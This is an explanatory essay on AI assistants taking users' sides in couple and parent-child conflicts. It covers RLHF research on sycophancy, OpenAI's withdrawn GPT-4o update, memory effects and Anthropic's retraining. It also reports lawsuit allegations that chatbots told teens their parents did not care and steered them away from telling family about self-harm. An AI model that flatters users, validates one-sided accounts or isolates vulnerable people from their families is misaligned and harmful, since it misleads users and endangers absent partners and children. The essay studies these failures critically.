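The Futurism interviews show that these things happen, but not how often. Harrison Dupré looked for relationships that people believed a chatbot had helped to destroy, so her reporting would miss couples who argued about ChatGPT for a week and made up. Nearly all the people she interviewed were going through a divorce, many with a custody dispute, which gives them a reason to say the marriage was sound before the chatbot. She also reviewed chat logs, recordings and court records, but the stories mostly come from one spouse, so readers have to judge the marriage from one side, much as the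 assistant does.

Harrison Dupré also acknowledges that some of the relationships may have been bad, and that the chatbots may have been right to encourage people to leave. Several spouses had accused their partners of abuse after long conversations with ChatGPT. The partners deny it, but neither their denials nor the conversations can show whether the accusations were true.

It is just as hard to tell whether the marriages were failing anyway. One husband said his marriage of nearly 15 years fell apart in about four weeks after his wife began analysing it with ChatGPT. He had thought they were doing well, but they had nearly separated in 2023, and the arguments that came back were old ones. People in troubled marriages have more reason to consult an assistant, so heavy use could be a symptom of the trouble, a cause, or both. In another case, the wife had bipolar disorder and stopped taking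 her medication while using ChatGPT intensively, which makes the chatbot's effect on the marriage even harder to isolate.

An assistant can also give a harsh verdict when it has both people's words. In Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025), a reporter describes recording a difficult talk with her partner, David, and uploading the transcript to ChatGPT with her own question. Its summary was damning, and she began to wonder whether she was carrying a "burnout level" of emotional labour. David said it felt like a cliché. She didn't question the verdict until another person prompted her to.

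### Secret chats and second assistants

A coalition can also do damage when the other person discovers it by accident. In *The New Relationship Minefield*, Haupt (2026) reported for TIME in October on people who found painful secrets in their partners' AI chat histories. According to the podcast episode *Her Boyfriend Talked to ChatGPT About Their Relationship and They Broke Up*, the writer Lindsey Hall found conversations titled "relationship issues and uncertainty" in which her boyfriend complained about her cats, her van and her recovery from an eating disorder.

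The episode's description blames ChatGPT for validating all of the doubts Hall's boyfriend had about her. But the doubts were his, and reading them in a diary or a long exchange with a friend could have hurt her as much. Hall doesn't regret reading the conversations. The discovery ended the relationship, but it was also useful to her, because she was 37, wanted children, and had learned that he was unsure about her. We can't tell from such stories how much of the effect came from the assistant's agreement and how much from the secrecy or the partner's actual views. People who look through a partner's chats may also already suspect something.

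Retaliation with a second assistant has the weakest evidence. Apart from anecdotes like the one about the partner who announced what "my AI" thought, the case for it is extrapolated from experiments in which no participant faced an opponent who also had an assistant. If a reply that takes one person's side makes that person surer, then two such replies should make both people surer, and Ana and Ben would each start their next argument with less doubt. But if they compared their conversations and saw that the same assistant had agreed with both of them, they might stop treating it as an authority and go back to arguing about the visit.

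### People who say it helped

*The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that assigned 258 people to a single session with a relationship chatbot or to a writing task about seeing a conflict differently. Participants improved on 13 of 14 outcomes, including relationship satisfaction and communication, but according to the review of research in *Are You Qualified, ChatGPT?*, the two groups improved by similar amounts.

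The trial is evidence that a chatbot built for the purpose can do about as well as an established writing exercise. It doesn't show that either one caused the improvement, because people tend to seek help when things are at their worst and some would have felt better anyway. It also provides little evidence about a general assistant that tells Ana she is right, because Amanda's designers built it to support relationships.

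*From Content to Strategy* (Wan and Hwang, 2026) reports interviews with 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI how to handle situations with friends, partners and family. About half said AI had little or no effect on their relationships, and the other half said it had helped. The first group's answer matches the majority answer in Pew's survey.

Several participants said AI helped them see a parent or partner more kindly. One woman, Coco, had lost all her money to a scam while living away from home, and her parents' reaction felt like blame. AI suggested they were probably worried about her. When she later explained her feelings to them, they were understanding, and she has since told them more about her life. Richard, who is blind, thought his parents saw him as a burden when they refused to let him attend his grandfather's funeral. AI suggested they feared the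 grief would overwhelm him and worried about his safety in a crowd. He said this made him more willing to talk to them and brought him closer to his family.

The assistant was guessing at motives in both cases, but its guesses favoured the absent parents and led to a conversation in which the parents could correct them. Coco's parents had that chance. But a charitable guess can also be wrong. If Richard's parents had been embarrassed by him, the assistant would have talked him out of a fair complaint about missing the funeral by making the same suggestion. Some participants similarly worried that AI's tendency to avoid conflict could hide deeper problems.

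Many participants went to AI because they thought their friends were biased. Kelly said her female friends almost always took her side and decided that "the guy's just not good", while she wanted an objective third party. The AI may have been objective, but a user's impression is weak evidence of that. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that, in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated models that sided with them and models that were critical as equally objective. One reason may be that replies that take the user's side often use measured, academic language and rarely say "you are right" outright.

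Wan and Hwang used social media posts and personal contacts to recruit people who had already used AI for this kind of advice. People who tried it once and regretted it may not have come forward, the opposite of the selection bias in Futurism's interviews. Wan and Hwang also spoke only to the users. Jimmy credits AI with teaching him to pick up on his girlfriend's hints, and he may be right that it brought them together, but the study doesn't include her account.

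Participants who found AI helpful tended to use it less over time. Some, including Jimmy, said they had learned to handle similar situations themselves, and others cut back because they worried about relying on it too much. Those who saw little effect on their relationships were more likely to keep using it, partly because it made them feel better.

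## Why might training teach an assistant to side with its user?

Companies train assistants partly on ratings of their replies, which usually come from the user or someone standing in for the user. The other person in the relationship doesn't rate them. Experiments show that people give higher ratings to replies that take their side, so training could teach an assistant to take sides without anyone intending it. Ratings may not be the main cause, though, because some models flatter their users before anyone trains them on ratings.

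### From a rater's choice to a model's habit

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Developers then fine-tune it on example requests with good replies, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. Preference training usually comes next. The model writes two replies to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to build a reward model, a second program that scores any reply.

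The Bradley-Terry formula links the scores to the choices. If reply A has score *a* and reply B has score *b*, the probability that a rater picks A is 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)), where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 0.5 gives 62%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Developers fit the reward model by working backwards from raters' choices to scores. If raters pick a reply that sides with the user over a balanced one 62% of the time, the reply that sides with the user should score about 0.5 higher.

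The assistant then writes more replies, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from changing too much. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version in which each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score). The number β sets how strongly training favours high-scoring replies.

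Suppose the model starts out equally likely to write the siding reply and the balanced one, and the siding reply scores 0.5 higher. If β is 1, the trained model sides with the user 62% of the time, as often as the raters did. If β is 4, it does so 88% of the time. Training can therefore turn a modest preference among raters into a strong one in the model. If raters lean towards balanced replies instead, a higher β makes siding rarer.

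### The person nobody asks

When Ana describes her quarrel with Ben, her request contains only her account. The person rating the reply might be Ana, pressing a thumbs-up button, or a paid worker whom the developer has asked to choose between replies as if they had written the request. Either way, the rating measures how good the reply looks from Ana's position. Ben's interests affect the score only if the rater thinks of him.

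Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ana rates a reply that sides with her 0.5 points higher than a balanced one, but the siding reply leaves Ben 1 point worse off. If Ben's interest has weight *w*, the siding reply leads by 0.5 − *w*.

| Weight on Ben's interest (*w*) | Siding reply's lead | Which reply wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | Siding |
| 0.25 | +0.25 | Siding |
| 0.5 | 0 | Neither |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | Balanced |
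| 1 | −0.5 | Balanced |

The choice flips at *w* = 0.5, which is Ana's gain divided by Ben's loss. The balanced reply wins if Ben counts more than half as much as Ana. But if Ben lost only 0.4 points from the siding reply, that reply would win even if they counted equally.

Ordinary preference training sets *w* to whatever weight the raters give Ben. Choosing a better value would be difficult, because the experiments on siding collected answers only from the user and so don't measure Ben's loss. Comparing his points with Ana's also requires a moral judgement that a rating scale can't supply.

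The rating may also be a poor measure of Ana's own interest, because she gives it on the train, before she has seen how Ben reacts to the message. If the reply that sides with her leads to a miserable week at home, she might have preferred the balanced one. A rating collected a week later could then favour the balanced reply, even if Ben's interest were given no weight.

### Do people reward replies that take their side?

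In their three experiments on willingness to make amends, Cheng and colleagues also asked participants to rate the replies. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the quality of siding replies higher by 0.64 and 0.90 points in the two experiments with imagined conflicts, and by 0.46 points in the live chat about a real one. They also had more trust in the ability and integrity of whoever gave the siding reply. In the live chat and one of the other experiments, they said they were about 13% more likely to return with similar questions.

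With these gains in the example and Ben's loss still at 1 point, the choice flips somewhere between 0.46 and 0.90. The invented gain of 0.5 therefore looks reasonable, but the measured gains may be too large because the alternative in these experiments was a reply that blamed the participant. A balanced reply might have lost by less. Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, whereas a rater compares two.

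Evidence from the choices that developers train on is more mixed. According to Shapira and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an early version of *ELEPHANT*, looked at 1,404 requests for personal advice in three collections of ratings. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more hedging, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Those raters rewarded sympathy, which an assistant can offer Ana without taking her side.

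In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three larger collections and separated claims that deserved agreement from those that did not. An AI grader judged how agreeable each reply was. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| Claims in the user's message | HH-RLHF (paid workers acting as users) | Chatbot Arena (real users voting) | Community Alignment (raters in five countries) |
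|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Moral or interpersonal claims with a serious case on both sides | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal claims the grader considered invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

For all claims taken together, the lean toward agreeable replies is weak. In Chatbot Arena, for example, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 28% of comparisons, less agreeable in 20%, and equally agreeable in the rest. But the lean is stronger in all three collections in the second row, which is the row that fits a quarrel like Ana and Ben's.

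The figures for invalid claims also differ sharply between the three collections, which suggests that who does the rating matters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request also rates the replies, because people tend to favour answers that match what they already believe. Chatbot Arena's voters rate replies to their own requests, and its figures for interpersonal claims are the highest. This isn't a proper test of the conjecture, because the collections also differ in the questions people asked and the instructions raters received.

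Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of questions. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the top-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. Training with a reward model can therefore make an assistant either more or less likely to agree with a user's mistake. However, raters can't check a claim like "Ben always puts his mother first" the way they can look up a fact.

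### The GPT-4o update

User ratings probably pushed ChatGPT towards agreeing with its users in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that the company finished releasing on 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

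OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

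Users' approval also helped the update get through testing. OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. If Ana had been in that group, a thumbs-up for the message to Ben would have counted in the update's favour.

OpenAI calls this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI did not publish a test that separates the effects. The case is good evidence that a developer used ratings of this kind and came to regret it, but not of how much of the change the ratings caused. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI promised to refine its training techniques and the model's instructions. In the later account, it added that it would test for sycophancy before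 releasing a model and could block a release because of it.

### Flattery before the ratings

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) challenge the usual explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training, so they could see when sycophancy appeared. The table gives each model's average score on four measures from *ELEPHANT*, which cover emotional validation, indirect advice and accepting the user's assumptions.

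| Model | After learning to predict text | After fine-tuning on example replies | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

The large increase comes from training on the example replies. Yang and colleagues also used two other benchmarks, one on political and philosophical opinions and one on factual questions. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Even models that had only learned to predict text often accepted the user's assumptions, possibly because most writing continues from what came before it instead of disputing it.

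These results weaken the case against raters but don't rule it out. Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example replies, so human ratings could have influenced the small models indirectly, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. When they measured sycophancy through the models' internal activity, the replies raters chose also scored higher on average than the rejected ones, for all three models. The preference training in this study used fixed sets of paired replies, whereas the GPT-4o update added ratings from people using the product. None of the four measures in the table tests whether a model would side with both Ana and Ben.

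### Other explanations

Missing information can't fully explain why an assistant sides with Ana, even though it has heard only from her. Reddit's voters read the same one-sided posts as the models, yet the models cleared about half of the writers whom the voters blamed. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng and colleagues also changed models' verdicts without adding any information about the conflict, by including a sentence that asked for direct advice, "even if critical". Without that sentence, GPT-4o cleared 52% of the writers whom Reddit blamed, and with it, 41%.

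But the sentence also led one Llama model to blame 77% of the writers whom Reddit had cleared, up from 38%. None of the methods tested improved Claude's or Gemini's results. An assistant that blamed Ana whenever she asked for frankness would help her no more than one that always agreed with her.

Training in empathy is a more promising explanation. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) also found that this training makes models more sycophantic. Its instructions for making replies warmer called for caring language, validation of the user's feelings and the tone of a trusted friend, while keeping all the facts unchanged. A model can follow these instructions without agreeing that Ben is selfish, but sympathy and agreement often occur together in ordinary conversation, so a model that learns one may also learn the other.

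An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows one way this could happen when an AI model does the rating, as is now common. They had Claude write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness instructions rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalized those that challenged the user's position. The social harmony instructions rewarded avoiding contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong.

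The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model with these instructions, and other copies with instructions that favoured the opposite of each value. For all 20 values, the model trained towards the value agreed inappropriately more often than the one trained against it. The average gap was only 3 percentage points (39.9% versus 36.9%), though it was 6 points for supportiveness. The researchers had picked these values expecting them to encourage agreement. When they chose 20 values at random, the model trained towards a value sometimes agreed inappropriately more often and sometimes less. The experiment is therefore evidence of a real risk in how developers write grading instructions, but it doesn't measure how much of the sycophancy in commercial assistants comes from them.

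An assistant might also side with Ana out of something like a lawyer's loyalty to a client, though loyalty doesn't require agreement. Developers do train assistants to serve the user, and one of the 20 sets of instructions told the grader to treat users as the authority on their own situation. But a loyal lawyer would warn Ana about the weak points in her case, starting with her sister's visit. GPT-4o's response to the extra sentence also fits loyalty poorly, because the verdict changed when the user seemed to want a different kind of answer, even though the user's interests hadn't changed.

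Pushback from users adds to the problem, although it explains only a small part of why Claude is more sycophantic about relationships than about other subjects. Yang and colleagues found that giving way to pushback doesn't depend on preference training either. When a user disputed a correct answer to a maths or medical question, three models that had only learned to predict text abandoned it 59–78% of the time. By the end of training, the rate had fallen in all three, to 43–68%.

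These explanations are compatible. A model might learn from ordinary text to accept the assumptions it is given, learn a sympathetic manner from example replies, and then keep both habits because raters seldom object.

### What memory adds

Many assistants now keep notes on their users and use those notes in later conversations. This happens after training, but it can change how far an assistant sides with its user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. They then asked five models about ten conflicts in which Reddit users had blamed the person who posted. Each model was tested under three conditions, with no background, with a student's full chat history, and with a short profile drawn from that history.

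| Model | Found no fault with the user, without background | Change with chat history | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

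For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the whole history it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction mattered more than the profile's contents. Some of the effect of chat history also had nothing to do with the user, since Gemini became 9 points more likely to find no fault after a set of unrelated conversations. The researchers left out romantic conflicts, so their study doesn't show whether a profile of Ana would have the same effect on advice about Ben.

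Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect when they tested 14 models with invented users. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and the user's own profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question.

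*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models that used memory systems with models that simply read the earlier chats. The memory systems made sycophancy worse, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts facts to remember. One remedy it proposes is to include the assistant's side of the conversation as well as the user's. Without that, the assistant's notes might say that Ben puts his mother first but leave out its own warning that it had heard only Ana's side, and her complaint would become a stored fact about him.

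In May 2025, OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a general effect. The later experiments make a general effect more plausible, though GPT 5.1's results suggest that developers can avoid it.

### Training in the other direction

Training might also teach an assistant not to side with its user. Anthropic tried this after finding that Claude was sycophantic in a quarter of conversations where users sought guidance about relationships. It first identified how users had drawn sycophantic replies from Claude, such as by criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. It then built synthetic relationship scenarios around those patterns.

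For each scenario, Claude wrote two replies, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. The procedure resembles ordinary preference training, except that the grade was based on a written standard rather than on the judgment of a user who would like to be right. A written standard can require fairness to someone who isn't there, so in the example with Ana and Ben, it gives the developer a way to raise *w* on purpose.

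Anthropic then ran what it calls a stress test. It took real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. Newer models continued these conversations as if they had written the earlier replies. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so this made it harder for the newer models to change course. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, another new model at the time, also improved on other kinds of personal guidance.

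In an example from Anthropic, a user asked whether their texts seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. If Ana had mentioned her sister's visit, her assistant would likewise need to use that information to give a fuller answer.

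The company warns that it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new scenarios, because many things change between one model and the next. To find out, it would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the scenarios and one without. Anthropic also chose the test conversations because earlier models had done badly in them, so the halving doesn't mean that the rate in everyday conversations fell from 25% to about 12%. And because Claude graded both the training and the results, the new models may partly have learned to give answers that a Claude grader rates highly.

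Differences between companies' models also suggest that siding with the user isn't inevitable. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, rates of inappropriate agreement without a profile ranged from 0.18% to nearly 48% across 14 models. All the models answered the same questions, so the gap must come from how developers built them, though the study can't show which choices mattered.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct correction, which lowers a reply's score when it agrees with a user who is wrong. They prove that the right penalty would stop preference training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. However, the developer needs a way to tell when the user is wrong. That is feasible for a question about a capital city, but for Ana's quarrel the developer would first have to decide, from her account alone, who was right about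 the visit.

### Do companies want assistants to take sides?

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy because it encourages people to use their products. Evidence supports part of this argument. People in their experiments preferred replies that sided with them and said they would use the AI again. OpenAI also released an update partly because the people who tried it seemed to like it.

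The rest is conjecture, because the experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they used an assistant more over the following months or paid for it. The experiments also can't show why a company trains its models as it does. A company could end up with an assistant that takes sides because it wants people to use the assistant more, or because it treats approval as a sign that the assistant is helping, and the thumbs-up signal would be the same in both cases.

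Companies also have reasons to keep their assistants from siding with the user. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, and Anthropic chose relationship advice as a target for retraining. Neither decision proves that a company would give up much revenue to make its assistant fairer to people like Ben. Proof would require a case where a fairer assistant measurably lost users and the company kept it anyway.

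## Can an assistant side with a child against parents, or with parents against a child?

An assistant can side with a child by agreeing that their parents are unfair, or with the parents by monitoring the child for them. Neither is quite a cross-generational coalition, because an assistant belongs to no generation. But these triads are less equal than the one with Ana and Ben. Ben can refuse to argue with Ana's assistant, but a fifteen-year-old can't stop her mother from taking her phone, and she depends on her mother for nearly everything else.

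The best-documented examples of an assistant siding with a child come from lawsuits, in which families quote chat logs to support claims for damages. These examples are extreme and provide little evidence of how often milder cases occur.

### The Texas case against Character.AI

Character.AI is an app for chatting with invented characters, some modelled on celebrities or video-game figures. In December 2024, two Texas families sued the company, its founders and Google. In their *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024), one mother alleges that several characters turned her son against his parents. The son, called J.F. in the complaint, was 17 and autistic, and had started using the app at 15 without his parents' knowledge.

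Many of the alleged exchanges began with ordinary complaints. J.F. wrote that his parents "tend to be overprotective to a degree", and a character dropped his qualifier, saying they were "way too protective" and wouldn't let him grow up. When his mother forgot to buy him a sharpener for his drawing, another character said it was as if his parents were trying to "kill your hobbies", and that this fitted a pattern of neglect. A friend might have said that the sharpener was annoying and asked whether he had reminded her.

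The most widely reported remark came after a teenager complained that his parents limited his screen time to two hours a day. According to Law Commentary's *Chatbot on Character.AI Hints to Teen User He Should Kill His Parents*, a character wrote that it was sometimes not surprised by news of a child killing their parents after a decade of abuse. It added, "I just have no hope for your parents." The family's lawyers argue that this presented murder as a reasonable response to the limits, while Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024) describes it as sympathy for children who kill their parents. The remark contains no instruction, but it likens a limit on screen time to ten years of abuse.

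Another alleged exchange is closer to triangulation. J.F. told a character that he planned to tell his parents he was hurting himself, so that they could help. The character answered that they didn't "sound like the type of people to care", and he replied, "You're right." If the exchange happened as alleged, the chatbot talked him out of telling the people best placed to help him. Other characters responded differently, and one asked him to promise not to hurt himself again and to call a hotline.

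The logs are better evidence of what the characters wrote than of how it affected J.F. His parents say he was gentle before he started using the app and became withdrawn and violent soon after. But he had already struggled at school, and a boy who is growing angry with his parents may also spend more time chatting with characters that express the same anger. The parents recovered only some of the chats, and their lawyers chose which ones to quote.

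Character.AI declined to discuss the lawsuit when it was filed, but said its separate model for teenagers made sensitive content less likely. In an earlier case against the company, a judge let most of a family's claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families, including in Texas. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October and that its chief executive partly blamed legal problems.

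### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. He had first used ChatGPT for homework. Most of the case concerns how ChatGPT responded to his suicidal thoughts, but his parents also allege in the lawsuit that it was "drawing him away from his real-life support system" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2025).

In one exchange reported by KVIA, after Adam discussed his brother, ChatGPT allegedly replied that his brother might love him but had "only met the version of you (that) you let him see", and then described what it had seen itself. This reply makes the brother an outsider and presents the chatbot as the one who understands Adam, even though it doesn't accuse the brother of anything.

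Another alleged exchange concerned Adam's wish that somebody would notice his distress and try to stop him. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, ChatGPT discouraged him from leaving a sign for his family to find and offered to make their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you". As in the Texas case, the chatbot allegedly steered a teenager away from letting his family know.

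OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). DW, which describes only the published parts of the chats, found a few suggestions to seek professional help and some advice against confiding in another person.

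Both accounts can be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still discourage someone from talking to their mother. The number of referrals is relevant to whether ChatGPT tried to get Adam help, but it doesn't settle the allegation that ChatGPT came between him and his family. To judge that, a court would need to read the whole chat history in order and see what Adam did after each reply.

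No court had decided the case by the start of December 2026. In February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped it with 11 other cases against OpenAI, over the Raines' objection. Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group has since grown to 33 cases. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the families are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

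Most teenagers who complain about their parents to an assistant are not in danger. Suppose Mia, who is fifteen, has to leave her phone downstairs at ten every night, and she asks an assistant whether her mother is controlling. If the assistant says that her mother doesn't trust her, it is guessing at a motive and giving Mia something to use against her mother in an argument. It could instead say that plenty of people her age would find the rule annoying, and ask what reason her mother gave. Mia may still think, perhaps rightly, that ten is too early.

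### How parents can use controls and alerts

J.F.'s parents had used parental controls to block any app rated above 12+ on his Apple device, but Apple's store listed Character.AI as 12+ until July 2024, so he could download it without asking. The filter checked only the app's rating, not what its characters wrote. His mother searched his texts, emails and notes in September 2023 and found no explanation for his behaviour. She discovered the app in November.

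Controls built into an assistant can respond to what is said in a conversation. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued the company. A parent and a teenager must both agree to link their accounts. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as memory and voice, but can't read the teenager's chats.

Alerts are the exception. If OpenAI's software detects signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, trained staff review the case. If they see signs of acute distress, the company contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification and shares only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe. A teenager can unlink the accounts, but the parent then gets a notice.

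These controls give parents much less information than some other ways of supervising a child:

| Kind of supervision | What the parent learns | What the child knows |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking apps by age rating | Which blocked apps the child asks for | That some apps need permission |
| Linked ChatGPT accounts, as launched in 2025 | That the child may be in acute distress | That the accounts are linked |
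| Keeping the screen in a shared room | Whatever is on the screen when the parent looks | That a parent may look at any time |
| AI that reads all the child's messages | Whatever the software selects and how it interprets it | Possibly nothing |

The last kind is the most likely to produce a coalition. If a monitoring program reported that Mia had been "manipulative" in messages to a friend, it would be interpreting her behavior for her mother, who would have its support in their next argument. An alert that Mia may be in danger doesn't support her mother's side in the argument about the phone. The parents who told YouGov they would accept AI monitoring were considering something closer to such a program than to ChatGPT's alerts.

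### Arguments for and against alerts

The main argument for alerts is that parents can't respond to a danger they don't know about. According to Fortune (2025), the Raines allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations were but did not end them. If that is true, the company had a warning it could have sent to his family. Parents are also responsible for their children in a way that a software company is not. A good alert can also work against triangulation by prompting the parent and child to talk to each other about the problem.

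One argument against alerts is that they may stop teenagers from confiding in anyone. If Mia expects her mother to hear about a bad night, she may write less or switch to an app without alerts. She would then lose whatever help the first assistant could give, and her mother would get no warning. The lawsuits don't show how many teenagers would do this, because they describe teenagers who used chatbots without alerts.

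False alarms are another problem, because serious danger is rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of every 10,000 teenagers are in serious danger in a given week. Software that detects nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 109 alarms, only nine of them real. If human reviewers then dismissed 90% of the false alarms and none of the real ones, parents would receive about 19 alerts, and roughly half would be real. Human review makes alerts far more accurate, but it also means that a stranger reads what a teenager thought was private.

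The most serious objection to alerting parents is that a parent may be abusive. If Mia is in distress because her father hits her, the alert could go to him. Leaving her words out of the alert offers some protection, but he could still demand to know what she had written. The company could contact another adult instead, but it would have to choose that adult using only Mia's account, or agree on one with her before anything went wrong.

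The strength of these objections depends on the kind of alert. Where a life may be at risk, a false alarm usually does much less harm than missing a real danger, and the case for telling a safe adult is strong. The case is much weaker for swearing, a secret boyfriend or a complaint about bedtime. An alert about any of these would mostly help parents enforce rules, and the child would lose a place to think.

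### Do ideas about family boundaries travel?

Families and cultures differ on what parents are entitled to know and who may correct whom. For *Who Guides Whom?* (2026), Biswas, Tuhin and colleagues interviewed 38 adults from Bangladeshi Muslim families between May and August 2026 about religion, authority and technology at home.

A teacher told one mother that her son was inattentive and mumbled to himself in class. ChatGPT suggested that she spend more time with him, talk to him and tell him stories. She did this for some days and says he now behaves this way much less. ChatGPT never dealt with the boy, but it shaped how his mother treated him, in this case by drawing her closer to him. However, nobody interviewed the boy, and he might have improved anyway.

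Another mother limited AI's role in her children's lives by configuring it to respond critically instead of agreeing with everything, and to sound professional. She worried that people could become emotionally dependent on a chatbot that behaved like a friend. Her settings address two of the behaviours alleged in the lawsuits, agreement and intimacy, without requiring her to read her children's conversations.

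Biswas and colleagues describe a man who brought an outside authority into an argument with his mother, although none of the quarrels they describe depended on an AI's verdict. He objected to how she travelled to a religious study gathering, and showed her a video of a preacher who said women should not travel this way without a *mahram*, a close relative they could not marry. She said the preacher was wrong and still wanted to go. The preacher's support for the son did not settle the argument, because his mother had her own understanding of the religion and no reason to defer to a stranger's.

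Authority in these families often depended on the subject, so this quarrel doesn't fit a simple picture of parents setting limits for children. Older relatives could remain the authority on religion while younger ones guided them online. When one father got a call offering a refund for his pilgrimage and asking for bank details, he phoned his daughter, who recognised a scam. A therapist who expected guidance to flow only from parent to child might see a problem in an arrangement that suited everyone.

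The Western clinical idea of a proper hierarchy between generations may therefore not apply well in other cultures. Wang and colleagues' results on Chinese adolescents who cared for their parents also suggest this. The idea of a coalition probably applies more widely, because it depends on one person being turned against another and not on who normally has authority. Some traditions have their own rules against such coalitions. Biswas and colleagues list *gheebat*, or backbiting, among the religious concepts that matter to their participants' community, and define it as speaking negatively about someone in their absence. A long session with an assistant about a mother's faults could breach that standard even if every complaint were accurate. But the standard could also stop a child from reporting mistreatment if it were applied too strictly.

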